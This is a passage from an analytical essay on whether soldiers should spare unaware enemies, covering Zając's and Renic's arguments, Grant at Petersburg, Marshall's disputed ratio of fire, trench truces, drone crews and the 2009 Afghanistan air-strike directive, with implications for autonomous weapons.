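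Zając also asks why the naked soldier feels safe. The soldier may have misjudged the distance to the enemy lines or ignored his training on snipers. Armies exploit every other kind of mistake, and nobody spares a man because his gun has jammed. Or he may have had good reason to feel safe, and his enemy took great trouble to reach him anyway. Hannibal lost many men and one of his eyes crossing the Arno marshes to surprise the Romans, and it would have been strange to expect him to warn them.

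These examples show that helplessness alone cannot protect a soldier, but they do not show that it is irrelevant. The law protects a wounded man who cannot defend himself, even if he is likely to recover and fight again, so future danger does not always outweigh present helplessness. Zając would answer that the wounded man is out of the fight for now, whereas the bather could pick up a rifle within minutes.

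His second objection is that rest is part of fighting. A soldier who washes, eats or sleeps is maintaining a military asset, just as he is when he cleans his rifle. If he stopped, his officers would order him to start again. Zając admits that nobody would order a soldier to write home or read a novel, but commanders allow such rest because a unit needs it. A soldier who lights a cigarette has not given up fighting, just as a driver who stops at a red light has not given up his trip. Zając says the soldier will be a threat again within the hour.

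A soldier can help his side even without firing. Zając imagines six men stopping someone in the street. One asks for his wallet, and the victim hands it over because there are six of them, even if the other five privately want no part in the robbery. Soldiers in uniform have shown much more openly that they will fight on command, so enemy commanders have to plan for every one of them, including those who secretly intend to miss. These points make it hard to claim that the bather has left the war, but they show only that he is still a combatant, which Walzer never denied. They leave open whether a soldier might have a good reason to let him live.

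Zając's third objection concerns time. Suppose a bath takes half an hour, including undressing and dressing, and this distance in time from combat protects the bather. Then fairness requires the same protection for every other soldier who is at least half an hour from fighting, including reserves, units marching to the front, and troops who have run out of ammunition. Supply troops may be days away from affecting a battle and staff officers months away, so nobody could attack them either. War would go back to the set battles of the early Greek city-states, until one side cheated and won. Zając calls this doctrine "War Presentism". Restrepo does not accept it, since he says troops marching towards battle are legitimate targets, so Zając concludes that Restrepo cannot rely on time at all.

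Restrepo could reply that he relies on a combination of features. Marching troops are doing military work and ought to expect an attack, while the bather is neither working nor expecting one. Zając answers that vulnerability adds nothing even when combined with other features. Readers who feel, as Lussu did, that the other man's ignorance changes the act will find little in Zając to change their minds. Others will think the reserves and the bather are equivalent.

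### Could anyone write the rule?

Zając's strongest points are about the practical difficulties. He imagines a sniper with a clear view of two men in an enemy trench, one taking a shower and the other cleaning his rifle. If the sniper may not shoot the man in the shower, may he shoot the other one? What if that man puts down the rifle and smokes a cigarette while looking out across no man's land, so that he is briefly serving as a lookout? What if he reads a book on military strategy, and the sniper cannot tell whether he is reading it for work or for pleasure?

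It is just as hard to say when the protection would end. If it ended only when the naked soldier chose to fight again, he could ambush the people who had just spared him. If it ended as soon as he noticed the danger, a sniper could deliberately miss with the first shot and lawfully kill him with the second. Protection would also create bad incentives, because a bathing soldier would not have to give up his freedom in exchange for safety, as a prisoner does. Soldiers who realised that a sniper was watching could pretend not to know and walk away. A company could choose not to post sentries, which would give each man two more hours of sleep and make it unlawful to attack them while they slept.

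These are good reasons against a new category in the law of war, but they are not decisive, because on Melzer's reading civilians who fight occasionally already lose and regain their protection. The United States, however, rejects that "revolving door" and would be unlikely to accept one for enemy troops. Zając mentions a narrower version that might be workable, which would protect only soldiers who had good reason to think they were safe. This would exclude most victims of long-range fire and ambushes. It would also require the sniper to judge whether his target had been careless, which he can rarely tell through a sight.

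The practical objections are weaker against a moral duty that leaves the judgement to the soldier. Graves had to decide only about one man in a bath, so he did not need a rule that also covered men smoking or reading books on strategy. A lawgiver or a programmer has to settle such cases in advance, and people who agree about the bather may well disagree about the man with the book.

### Praiseworthy but not required

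An intermediate view between Restrepo's and Zając's is that nobody owes the naked soldier mercy, but showing it can still be admirable. Renic develops this view from Walzer's remark about supererogation. He sees an obstacle that Walzer mentions only briefly. A soldier has duties to his own side, including a duty to fight, and it seems odd to praise someone for exceeding one duty by breaking another.

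Renic borrows an answer from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In Kamm's example, a woman on her way to a lunch she has promised to attend comes across a car crash and offers one of her kidneys to a victim. She misses the lunch, but we still admire her. Renic concludes that battlefield mercy can be praiseworthy in the same way if the good of sparing the enemy outweighs the duty to kill him. He thinks this is possible only when the enemy poses no immediate physical threat.

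The analogy favors the soldier, because the person waiting at the restaurant loses only an hour, while a spared enemy may later kill one of the soldier's comrades. But Renic overstates how often the conflict arises when he describes a duty to kill the enemy whenever possible, since most orders let the soldier decide whether to take a particular shot. Lussu believed he was failing in his duty, but it is less clear that Orwell was failing in his.

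Soldiers can sometimes spare enemies while giving up almost no military advantage. In the Gulf War of 1991, British helicopter pilots circled over Iraqi tanks to warn the crews, who could climb out before the pilots destroyed the tanks. The pilots still gained most of the military benefit, which came from destroying the tanks. One pilot said afterwards that they had total superiority but did not use it, and could feel at peace with themselves. Renic contrasts this with the attacks on Iraqi troops retreating along what became known as the Highway of Death, where Western forces bombed for ten hours, killed about four hundred fighters and lost nobody. Most observers accepted that the attack was legal, but many found it excessive.

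Renic also argues that even a lawful killing can cause what psychologists and veterans call moral injury, the lasting harm that people suffer when they have acted against their own values. Brandon Bryant, who operated American Predator drones, recalled waiting for a group of men to settle down in bed and then killing them in their sleep. He called it "cowardly murder", close to the word Lussu used for the shot he did not take.

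### Grant at Petersburg

The largest act of restraint in this literature was General Grant's at Petersburg, Virginia, in the last days of the American Civil War. *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant* describes how he and General Meade entered the city on the morning of 3 April 1865 and sheltered from musket fire behind a house. When they looked round the corner, they could see Confederate soldiers crowding the streets and the low ground by the Appomattox River, presumably near the bridge. Artillery could have killed a great many of them, but Grant did not send for it.

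Grant gives two reasons. He was sure that Lee, the Confederate commander, was trying to escape, and he wanted to pursue him at once. He also "had not the heart" to fire artillery into a mass of beaten and fleeing men, and he hoped to capture them soon. The men knew they were in danger, so they were not naked soldiers in Restrepo's sense, and they had not surrendered. The law allowed Grant to shell them, as it generally allows attacks on retreating troops.

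*No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) argues that by sparing the enemy in this episode, Grant put his own soldiers' lives at risk and slightly lowered his chance of achieving his aims. (Zając sets the episode during the evacuation of Richmond, but Grant's own account places it in Petersburg.) Over the following week, Zając writes, units that Grant had let go fought his men in some of the most desperate fighting of the war. Grant also worried that the Confederates would escape and become a guerrilla force, which he avoided through great effort, luck and other people's decisions.

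The memoirs make the decision look somewhat less harmful to the Union. Zając quotes the sentence about Grant's heart but not the one before it, in which Grant says that he wanted to pursue immediately. Waiting for the guns might have lost him time he needed to get ahead of Lee. Grant also recalls that the Confederates grew more despondent every day, especially after their defeat at Sailor's Creek, and threw away their arms. Lee surrendered six days after the scene at the bridge. Some Union soldiers surely died fighting men whom the artillery would have killed, but Grant correctly expected to capture the Confederates soon.

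Zając thinks that Grant had two advantages that ordinary soldiers lack. As commanding general, he knew the tactical and strategic situation, so he could estimate the risk with some accuracy. He also had the legal authority to put his troops in more danger, though Zając says he may not have had the moral authority. A private who lets an enemy walk away rarely knows what that man will do next, and has no authority to risk his comrades' lives. Zając therefore infers that acts of mercy by low-ranking soldiers do more harm than good on average, provided their side is fighting for something worthwhile.

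### What one spared enemy costs

Whether Zając is right about the average depends partly on arithmetic. An invented example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose that an enemy army has 100,000 soldiers and will kill 10,000 people on our side during the rest of the war. The average enemy soldier will then kill 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 people. If one of our soldiers spares an average enemy whom he could have killed, our side can expect to lose about 0.1 more lives. Ten such decisions would lead to about one more death on our side and save up to ten lives on theirs.

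If an enemy life counts as much as one of our own, sparing the man is clearly better. If it counts for nothing, any risk at all is too much. Call the weight of an enemy life *w*, where 1 means equal to ours, and call the chance that he leaves the fight before doing any further harm *c*. Sparing him then does more good than harm when

*w* > 0.1 × (1 − *c*).

| Weight of an enemy life (*w*) | No chance that he leaves the fight early (cost 0.1) | 80% chance that he does (cost 0.02) |
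|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spare | Spare |
| 0.05 | Shoot | Spare |
| 0.01 | Shoot | Shoot |
| 0 | Shoot | Shoot |

Grant hoped to capture the Confederates soon, which corresponds to a high value of *c*. This lowers the risk of sparing each man, but he was deciding about a whole crowd, and the small risks added up.

Soldiers differ widely from this average. A baker may never harm anyone, while an artillery observer may help to kill dozens. Trevelyan's sleepwalker was more dangerous than average because he might have reported where the trenches were. If his report raised the risk of death by two percentage points for each of thirty men there, it would add 0.6 expected deaths to the original 0.1. To justify sparing him, Trevelyan would then have needed to value the German's life at more than 0.7 of one of his own men's, so the sergeant's complaint was quite reasonable on those numbers.

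The calculation also assumes that the spared man survives the war. If he has only an even chance of surviving, the good that mercy does is halved and *w* has to exceed 0.2. Graves's mercy did almost no good, and almost no harm to the British, because the sergeant fired immediately.

Zając is right that a private cannot put a figure on any of this, but ignorance does not by itself favour shooting. If the private does not know whether the man in his sights is a baker or an observer, the average is his best estimate, and with these figures it favours mercy for anyone who values an enemy life at more than a tenth of a comrade's. The main danger is that he will misjudge the average. He can see the man with the cigarette but not the comrade who may die next month, which would bias him towards mercy. Fear and anger presumably bias many soldiers towards shooting.

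Zając's conclusion therefore depends less on what privates know than on how little weight he gives to an enemy's life. He claims that an unjust aggressor has no right to have his interests weighed against the risks his aggression creates, so even a small gain in the defenders' safety is enough to justify killing him. Zając does not think the naked soldier is worthless, and says that even a fundamentally good person may be killed while fighting for an unjust cause. But a soldier could accept that the man has no right to mercy, still think his death would be a loss, and choose to take some risk to spare him. Zając agrees that this would be generous if the soldier bore the whole risk himself, but he objects to imposing it on comrades who have not consented.

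Lussu at least asked his corporal, but not the other Italians along that front, who would also have to face the Austrian officer. The risk to comrades who were not consulted is probably the best argument against sparing the naked soldier. But it needs qualification, because the law of war imposes similar risks. Soldiers who accept a surrender in the middle of a battle have to guard the prisoners, and some of them may die as a result. Their comrades know the rule about prisoners in advance, however, and benefit from it if they are captured, whereas nobody in Trevelyan's trench had agreed to a rule about sparing an enemy who was enjoying the sunrise.

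Sparing enemies can save lives on our own side if they show restraint in return. Zając accepts that in the First World War, sparing enemies who posed no immediate threat could grow into an unspoken local truce, which reduced deaths on both sides. Suppose each enemy we spare creates a 15 per cent chance that the other side will spare one of our men whom it would otherwise have killed. For each enemy spared, our side then saves 0.15 lives and loses 0.1 on average, so even someone who gives enemy lives no weight has reason to show mercy.

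Sparing enemies has a further benefit not counted in the numbers. Zając suggests that human troops who never showed mercy to armed enemies might be psychologically incapable of fully respecting the law towards civilians and prisoners, because both kinds of conduct draw on the same attitudes. An army that trained its soldiers to suppress every impulse like Lussu's might kill more enemies but also commit more war crimes. Zając adds that this would not apply to a machine, whose treatment of prisoners need not depend on whether it spares anyone else.

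Whether it is right to spare an enemy depends most on the justice of the war. If our side is the aggressor, many philosophers, though not Walzer, hold that our soldiers have no right to kill the defenders. As Renic points out, a soldier who spares one of them is then only refraining from a wrong. Zając agrees that sparing naked soldiers makes moral sense when both sides are in the wrong and their armies are largely conscripts, and he gives the First World War as an example. Even in a just war, he sees some reason to spare conscripts, which grows stronger the more severely their own side coerces them. He is most sympathetic to child soldiers and to people forced to fight by threats against their families, and he suggests changing the orders given to autonomous weapons for these cases. But the comrades put at risk by sparing an enemy are innocent too, and he does not think that coercion usually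 outweighs the risk to them.

A soldier who tried to follow this advice would have to know whether his war was just, and most soldiers think theirs is, as Lussu did. If he had applied Zając's test according to his own beliefs, he would have shot the Austrian officer, even though Zając thinks mercy was usually right in that war. Walzer avoids the problem by giving soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill and leaving mercy to their discretion, but this doesn't help Lussu decide when to show mercy.

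All these figures describe one decision by one soldier. A general order to spare every unaware enemy would change how both armies behaved, so multiplying 0.1 by the number of men spared would not give its total effect. Enemy soldiers who learned of the order could rest in the open and post fewer sentries, which would free more of them to fight. The army under the order could no longer use ambushes or surprise attacks, and this would hurt a weaker army most. An occasional refusal like Lussu's has none of these effects, because the Austrian officer did not know anyone was there and could not have counted on being spared.

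## How often soldiers hold fire, and why

Lussu's Austrian officer lived because a lieutenant and a corporal would not shoot him, and nobody knows how many other men have been spared this way. The number matters to the argument about autonomous weapons. If soldiers often spare enemies they could lawfully kill, replacing them with machines that fire at every lawful target would kill many more people, but if they do so once in ten thousand chances, the difference would be small. S. L. A. Marshall, an American newspaperman who became an army historian in the Second World War, gave the best-known figure on soldiers who do not fire. He claimed that at least three in four American infantrymen did not fire, or did not keep firing, at the enemy.

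### Marshall's ratio of fire

Marshall made the claim in *Men Against Fire* (1947) and strengthened it as the book went on. According to American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot*, he first warned commanders that no more than a quarter of their men would strike a real blow, even in well-trained and experienced units. Later he put the average at 15 per cent over a whole engagement, with a quarter as the maximum for the most aggressive companies. His definition of a firer was generous and included any man who had made some use of his weapon.

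Marshall offered several explanations for the figure, which do not fit together well. He thought that in any workplace a few people do most of the work and the rest contribute little. He also thought that fear makes a man inert, and that civilisation has taught the normal man to fear aggression so deeply that it keeps him from firing when he is hardly aware of it. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, takes this last idea as Marshall's interpretation of the figure, and thinks it became popular partly because it appeals to people who would like to believe that most of us could never kill.

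Even if Marshall was right, his reluctant riflemen held fire from a general reluctance to kill, not from mercy like Lussu's. Lussu looked at one man and decided that shooting him would be murder. Marshall's riflemen made no decision, and their reluctance protected enemies who were trying to kill them as much as it protected an enemy taking a bath.

Hughes (1991), in *Book Review by Wayne P. Hughes, Jr. of Men Against Fire*, defends Marshall but takes the book to say that soldiers stop fighting because they are isolated, not because they recognize the enemy's humanity. On his reading, riflemen spread out to survive and lose contact with one another, and the remedy is to train them to fight in small groups of companions.

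### Where the figure came from

Marshall said he got his figures from group interviews. After a night battle on Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943, he assembled the survivors and questioned them together for four days, until their accounts fit together. He used this method for the rest of the war. In the book he wrote that he had interviewed about 400 rifle companies. In lectures he raised the number to 603, and by 1957 he had lowered it to something over 500.

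Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, checked whether Marshall could have interviewed 400 companies. By Marshall's own standard, an interviewer needed two to four days with a company to reconstruct one day of combat. At two days each, 400 companies would have taken him 800 days without a break. Marshall reached Britain in late June 1944, and by Spiller's most generous estimate, quoted in American Heritage, he would have finished in October or November 1946, but he had gone home in 1945.

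Spiller also found no trace of the counting in Marshall's letters or surviving notebooks, and concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, adds that Marshall often hinted at having commanded infantry in combat, though his service file contains no record of it.

John Westover, Marshall's wartime assistant, sat in on most of the interviews and told Spiller that he did not remember Marshall asking who had fired. *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*, a letter that American Heritage printed in reply to its article, is evidently by Westover. He writes that of course Marshall did not ask, because soldiers would have answered about as accurately as schoolchildren asked whether they had brushed their teeth. He puts the true number of interviews at perhaps a hundred and says Marshall was wrong to report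 a quantity he could not measure. Spiller also reported that Westover did not remember discussing with Marshall how many men fired, but Westover insists that they did. Like Marshall, he believed that a large share of American soldiers were not aggressive.

This deserves some weight because it is the impression of a man who had seen combat and talked to many soldiers afterwards, but it is no reason to prefer a figure of 15 per cent to one of 40.

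Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, adds the recollections of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to a few such interviews in Korea in 1953. Marshall would sit in a bunker with about half a dozen tired men for an hour or two, ask what they had seen and done, and take occasional notes. Firing came up, but he did not press the point. Brennan was recalling a different war almost fifty years later, so his evidence about the 1947 book is indirect. Chambers still concludes that the figure "was probably a guess".

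Makin, the battle that Marshall studied most closely, provides evidence of too much firing rather than too little. The army's official account, which two other historians edited from his manuscript, describes aimless shooting by "trigger-happy" men. One soldier ran along the shore shouting that there were a hundred and fifty Japanese in the trees. Men fired at bushes and treetops, and kept firing after he admitted he had seen nobody and others shouted at them to stop. Engen says Marshall later explained in his memoirs that he had not reported this at the time because he already believed too little firing was the more serious problem.

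### The Canadian records

Engen tested the theory on the Canadian army, which from 1943 fought the same enemy in the same theatres as the Americans, with similar equipment. His main source was a long questionnaire about battle experience. Infantry captains, majors and lieutenant colonels filled it in as they came out of the line in Italy and north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945, according to History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys*. Engen analysed the forms in a thesis, *Canadians Against Fire*, and then in a book. *Against A Noble Lie*, a review of the book, reports that he read 161 questionnaires and that no officer complained of too little fire or of men refusing to take part, and that they worried more about their troops firing too much.

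A second body of evidence comes from technical staff who studied how infantrymen used their weapons. They visited more than a hundred rifle companies between June 1944 and May 1945 and interviewed both privates and officers. Engen found no sign that they had uncovered widespread non-participation, although their work should have revealed it.

He is careful about what this proves, since silence in a report is not positive evidence, and some wartime American reports did describe non-firing as a problem independently of Marshall. A more important limit for the question of mercy is that a company commander would notice if four-fifths of his riflemen never fired, but not if one of them let a German walk back to his trench. The Canadian records therefore make a mass refusal to shoot very unlikely, at least in that army, but they don't show how often soldiers spared individual men.

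### Waiting, hiding and having nobody to shoot at

Engen also argues that Marshall's number, even if correct, does not show that most soldiers cannot bring themselves to kill. Marshall rarely spent more than a few days with a company, so he saw most companies after only one action. If 20 men in a hundred fired that day, he could not tell whether the same 80 would not fire in the next battle either, or whether different men fired each time. Only the first pattern would suggest that the 80 could not bring themselves to kill.

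Soldiers have many reasons for not firing. Engen's list includes fear, exhaustion, passive resistance to the army, lack of a target, and fire discipline, which means deliberately holding fire until it will have the most effect. He finds good documentary evidence for all of these, but thinks an inborn resistance to killing is extremely difficult to prove.

Fire discipline may explain much of why soldiers hold fire. A training letter to Canadian commanders in March 1943 quoted officers back from North Africa, who said that troops always opened fire too soon and only gave away their position. In May 1944 an army training magazine printed instructions for soldiers to keep waiting, even if they were frantically excited. In Samuel Stouffer's wartime surveys of American soldiers, new replacements were more prone to shoot before they could see a target than to freeze. So a company that fires less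 than it used to may have become better at killing. Its men may be letting an enemy come closer so that they can hit him, with no intention of sparing him.

Other soldiers did not fire because they had no target. In the hedgerows of Normandy and the woods further east, they could seldom see far, and the enemy rarely showed himself. Many men in an attacking division were also in reserve. Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded an American rifle company in Germany, estimated that about 1,500 men out of 13,000 moved forward against the enemy in a textbook assault, though the eight companies of 125 men he describes add up to at most 1,000. By either figure, most of the men who did not fire that day would never have had the chance.

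### Truces in the trenches

On quiet parts of the Western Front in the First World War, opposing units sometimes left each other alone by unspoken agreement. Tony Ashworth called this the "live and let live system" in *Trench Warfare, 1914–1918* (1980), his book on these truces. Engen says the truces had as much to do with not wanting to die for no reason as with not wanting to kill.

Suppose a soldier can see the enemy's cooks carrying soup up to their front line every evening. If he shoots one, somebody will probably shoot at his own cooks the next day and both companies will go hungry, but the other side may let his cooks pass if he holds fire. The companies do not have to like each other or even speak, because each can see whether the other is keeping the arrangement and can punish a breach within minutes.

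This restraint is often withheld lawful fire, since the cooks are soldiers and nobody has to shoot at them unless an officer has ordered it. Whether it is mercy depends on whether the men would still hold fire if the enemy could no longer retaliate. Men who had held back only to protect their own meals would start shooting. Lussu presumably would not, and the British helicopter pilots who warned Iraqi tank crews in 1991 had total superiority when they did so. In many trenches the motives must have been mixed, and men who began holding fire as a bargain may well have come to feel some sympathy for the enemy after weeks of watching the same few Germans hang out their washing.

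A designer could copy the soldiers' bargain to hold fire more easily than their warmth toward the enemy. The designer could program a weapon not to fire on a stretch of front until somebody there opened fire. The program would not need to value anyone's life, but the enemy would have to notice the pattern and trust it, as the men in the trenches did.

Truces also distort any count of the shots soldiers chose not to fire. Two companies that leave each other alone for a month pass up thousands of shots. A historian who recorded each one as an act of mercy would greatly overstate how much mercy soldiers showed in the quiet sectors of the Western Front.

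### Watching through a camera

The crew of a large armed drone usually sit far from the battlefield, so neither fear nor the hope of a truce explains much of what they do. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay that favours autonomous weapons, says that a typical operator watches a target for many minutes or even hours, and gets to know the people he watches, including wives and children, far better than an artillery officer or an infantryman does. The essay says this partly explains the high reported rates of post-traumatic stress among drone operators.

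If that is right, drone crews are often in Lussu's position, safe and able to watch an enemy's ordinary life for a long time. They don't necessarily decide as he did. Brandon Bryant watched a group of men settle down to sleep and then killed them. Distress among operators suggests that many dislike what they have done or seen, but it doesn't measure how often they held fire. When crews hold off because children are near the target, they may only be obeying the law on harm to civilians.

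Distinguishing mercy from legal duty is especially important with small drones that hunt single soldiers, which both sides use in Ukraine. Suppose a soldier looks up at one, drops his rifle and raises his hands, and the operator guides him into captivity. Killing him would be a crime because he has surrendered, though the video may look like an act of mercy. A soldier who only stares at the drone, or sits down and lights a cigarette, is still a lawful target. An operator who flies away from him has withheld lawful fire, unless he left because his battery was running low or he was looking for a tank.

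A pleading gesture is harder to classify, because one viewer may see a surrender where another sees a frightened man still holding a rifle. If a published clip ends before anyone takes him prisoner, it may not show whether he was surrendering, and the caption usually comes from the army that flew the drone.

### Soldiers who do worse than the law allows

The freedom that let Lussu lower his rifle also lets soldiers behave much worse than the law allows. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines could behave more ethically than human soldiers, relies heavily on a survey of US troops in Iraq that the Army Surgeon General's office produced in 2006. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* calls the results "staggering", citing the war crimes that troops admitted, those they saw but did not report, and their ignorance of what a war crime is.

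*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopaedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives figures that probably come from the same survey. Up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. These percentages measure loyalty and silence, not how often troops committed such crimes, because a marine who would cover for a friend may never have seen anyone harm a civilian. They do suggest that official records miss many of these crimes, so unlawful violence is hard to count for some of the same reasons as restraint.

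The legal scholar Heller argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that biases and negative emotions inevitably accompany compassion, and that declining to kill lawful targets is more likely to make war less humane than more humane. The first claim affects any count of soldiers holding fire, whether or not the second is right. A soldier who spares a man with a cigarette may shoot a similar man later that week because a friend has died in between. He may also feel compassion more easily for an enemy who resembles him. Anyone who lists cases of mercy should therefore also list cases where compassion might have stopped a soldier from firing but did not.

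Only some of those failures are reasons to prefer the machine. Friday's shot was lawful, so a weapon that attacked every lawful target would have fired it too, and would also have killed the man the soldier spared on Monday. When soldiers fail to show compassion to lawful targets, an army has less restraint to lose by using such a weapon, but it gains no reason to prefer one. The soldiers' crimes do give it a reason, because a machine that applied the law exactly would not shoot prisoners or villagers in revenge. The army would have to weigh that benefit against the lawful targets the machine would never spare.

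### Why nobody can calculate a rate

A rate of mercy would be a fraction. The top number would be the enemies whom soldiers spared for their own sake, and the bottom number all the occasions when a soldier had a lawful target in view, knew it, and was free to shoot or not. A firing ratio like Marshall's gives neither. Here are two invented companies of a hundred riflemen, in each of which exactly 20 men fire:

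| What the riflemen did | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Fired at an enemy they could see | 10 | 10 |
| Fired without seeing one | 10 | 10 |
| Saw nobody and did not fire | 60 | 50 |
| Saw an enemy but had orders to wait | 10 | 10 |
| Saw an enemy but were too frightened or exhausted to fire | 10 | 14 |
| Saw an enemy and spared him for his own sake | 0 | 6 |

In Company A, 20 men saw an enemy and were free to shoot, and none showed mercy. In Company B, 30 men were in that position and six (20 per cent) showed mercy. Marshall would have reported the same ratio of fire for both. Better interviews might distinguish some of the reasons men did not fire, but only if each man knew his reason and was willing to give it.

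Memoirs are especially useful for learning why soldiers held fire. They can't show how often it happened, because they don't give the total number of chances to fire. Orwell and Graves were writers who each remembered one striking incident, and neither recorded every enemy he had seen through his sights. A soldier might prefer to forget sparing an enemy who later killed a comrade, and an American with a duty to fire would have been admitting to a possible offence by describing his decision not to.

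A soldier who holds fire leaves no casing or body that the unit might report. The spared man usually never learns that anyone was aiming at him, so the soldier may be the only witness.

Heller discusses a similar gap in the data on human targeting errors. One of his critics, Bo, objects that nobody can compare human and machine errors without such data. Heller agrees that the concern is legitimate, since researchers cannot fully reproduce combat in an experiment. But he replies that psychologists have learned a lot about how people decide under pressure, and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. The accuracy data cover only shots that soldiers fired, so they cannot show how often soldiers spare someone they could lawfully shoot.

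Drone video could fill part of the gap. If an army kept the footage along with the orders, an analyst could count the times a crew had permission to strike an identified enemy and did not, but would have to ask the crews why they held fire.

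## Orders stricter than the law: Afghanistan from 2009 and Washington since 2025

A commander can order his troops to hold fire more often without knowing how often they already do. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new American commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ordered his troops to refrain from some attacks that the law of war allowed. In 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to end "overbearing" rules of this kind. His department then demanded that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their products, and it is still in court with the one company that refused.

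### The directive of July 2009

In May 2009 American aircraft bombed the village of Garani, in Farah province, during a long firefight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), at least 26 civilians died. US Central Command's investigators concluded in June that the strikes had been lawful. They nevertheless recommended that commanders treat avoiding civilian casualties as fundamental to success when troops face no direct or imminent threat.

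McChrystal had taken command four days before Central Command published that conclusion. On 6 July NATO released the unclassified parts of his tactical directive, which the U.S. Air Force summarised for its own personnel. He told commanders to "scrutinize and limit" close air support against residential compounds and other places where civilians were likely to die, and he allowed them to bomb compounds only under very limited conditions.

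Suppose two Taliban fighters shoot at a patrol from a farmhouse, and the patrol believes a family is inside. The fighters are lawful targets, but lawyers could argue at length about whether an air strike would do excessive harm to the family. Under the directive, the patrol's commander often did not need to settle that question, because he was not to bomb the house if his men could safely break off the fight.

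McChrystal's reason was strategic. He wrote that his forces might win tactical victories and still suffer "strategic defeats" if they alienated the population. His restraint was prudence applied to a whole campaign, and it concerned civilians, so if the two fighters in the farmhouse survived, it was because a family was with them.

The directive allowed for self-defence. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the aim was to restrict close air support to cases where international or Afghan troops were in imminent danger of being overrun. When a reporter asked whether the directive would encourage insurgents to hide behind civilians, the force's spokesman, Gregory Smith, replied that they already did.

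### Civilian deaths before and after

The UN mission in Afghanistan published yearly counts of civilian deaths. They show a clear change in who was killing civilians:

| Year | Deaths insurgents caused | Deaths international and Afghan government forces caused | Of these, deaths in air strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,160 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 1,630 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,080 | 440 | 171 |

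From 2008 to 2010, deaths from air strikes fell by more than two-thirds, while the war grew and insurgents killed far more people. Deaths that the international and Afghan forces caused by other means hardly changed (from 276 to 269), roughly as one would expect if limits on air strikes had caused the fall. However, the figures cannot show how much McChrystal's order contributed, because it took effect halfway through 2009, his predecessor had issued a directive on the same subject in 2008, and the number and location of troops also changed.

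McChrystal wanted fewer civilian deaths partly because he assumed that killing civilians created more enemies. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) tested this assumption in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, using records of 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes (PRI, 2013). They paired districts with similar trends in violence and compared what happened after international forces harmed civilians in one but not the other. A typical incident led to about six additional clashes in an average district over the next six weeks.

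According to a news summary reposted on the forum Army.ca, each civilian the international force killed predicted another 0.03 attacks per 1,000 inhabitants. A typical incident harmed two civilians and an average district had 83,000 people, so the rounded figures give 2 × 0.03 × 83, or about five attacks. The published estimate of six presumably comes from unrounded numbers.

The timing and location of the attacks left the economists with local revenge as the explanation. If civilians had stopped giving information to the troops, attacks should have risen almost at once, but the economists found no short-run effect. If the Taliban had benefited mainly from propaganda, casualties in one district should have raised violence elsewhere, but they did not.

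Condra and colleagues found no similar reaction in Iraq, but Condra and Shapiro did find one when they later analysed the war in more detail. Shapiro (2014) summarised that finding in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*. Another study of Iraq, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used declassified records of tips to the American-led coalition. Tips fell after government forces inadvertently killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them.

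Together these studies support McChrystal's assumption fairly well, though none tested his directive. Matching also has limits, because troops who are about to begin an offensive may both harm more civilians and provoke more attacks, even in a district whose past looks like its neighbour's.

### The soldiers' complaint

Many soldiers thought the rules put Afghan civilians' safety ahead of their own. Time (2010) described months of grumbling in the ranks about the added danger. The complaint was both that the rules got soldiers killed and that they discouraged soldiers from using even the force the rules still allowed.

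The evidence for the second part is better. APA's *Petraeus clarifies rules on Afghan air strikes* (2010), a Reuters story, reported concerns that some troops had been too cautious and avoided calling in air power against insurgents. General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010 and revised the directive that August. According to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*, he forbade subordinate commanders to restrict it further without his approval. The ban suggests he thought officers below him had been adding restrictions of their own.

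An officer who approves a strike that kills a family can expect an investigation, but he probably won't face one for refusing a strike if the patrol is left frightened but unhurt. Each level of command therefore has a reason to set a slightly stricter limit than the one it received, and by the time the rule reaches a sergeant, it may be much stricter than the general intended.

The claim that the rules led to more American deaths is harder to test. Deaths rose in 2009 and 2010, but so did the number of American troops, many of whom went to the most violent districts. A fair comparison would need similar units that fought under different rules.

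The soldiers and the economists could also both be right. Assume, for illustration, that one insurgent attack in 40 kills a soldier. The six extra attacks that follow a typical incident then cost 0.15 soldiers' lives. Now imagine two patrols under fire from houses with civilians inside:

- An air strike would lower the first patrol's expected deaths from 0.30 to 0.05. It saves 0.25 lives there and costs 0.15 later, so fewer soldiers die if the patrol calls for the strike.
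- An air strike would lower the second patrol's expected deaths from 0.10 to 0.05. It saves only 0.05 and still costs 0.15, so fewer soldiers die if the patrol holds back.

This counts only soldiers, and anyone who also counts the civilians in the houses will favour holding back more often. But even in the second case, the patrol takes all of the immediate risk, while the benefit goes mostly to people who will be on the same roads next month. A soldier in that patrol could accept every figure in the study and still be right that the rule had put him in more danger that day.

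Journalists disagreed about whether Petraeus had loosened the rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan war* described him as having relaxed them slightly, while Time described him as having "doubled down" on McChrystal's orders and added restrictions. Both readings had some support. Petraeus stopped junior commanders from tightening the rules and stressed the right of self-defence, but he also issued new guidelines on air strikes and artillery where civilians were likely to be present. The basic policy continued after he left, and General John Allen issued his own version in November 2011 (ISAF 2011).

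### A medal for not shooting

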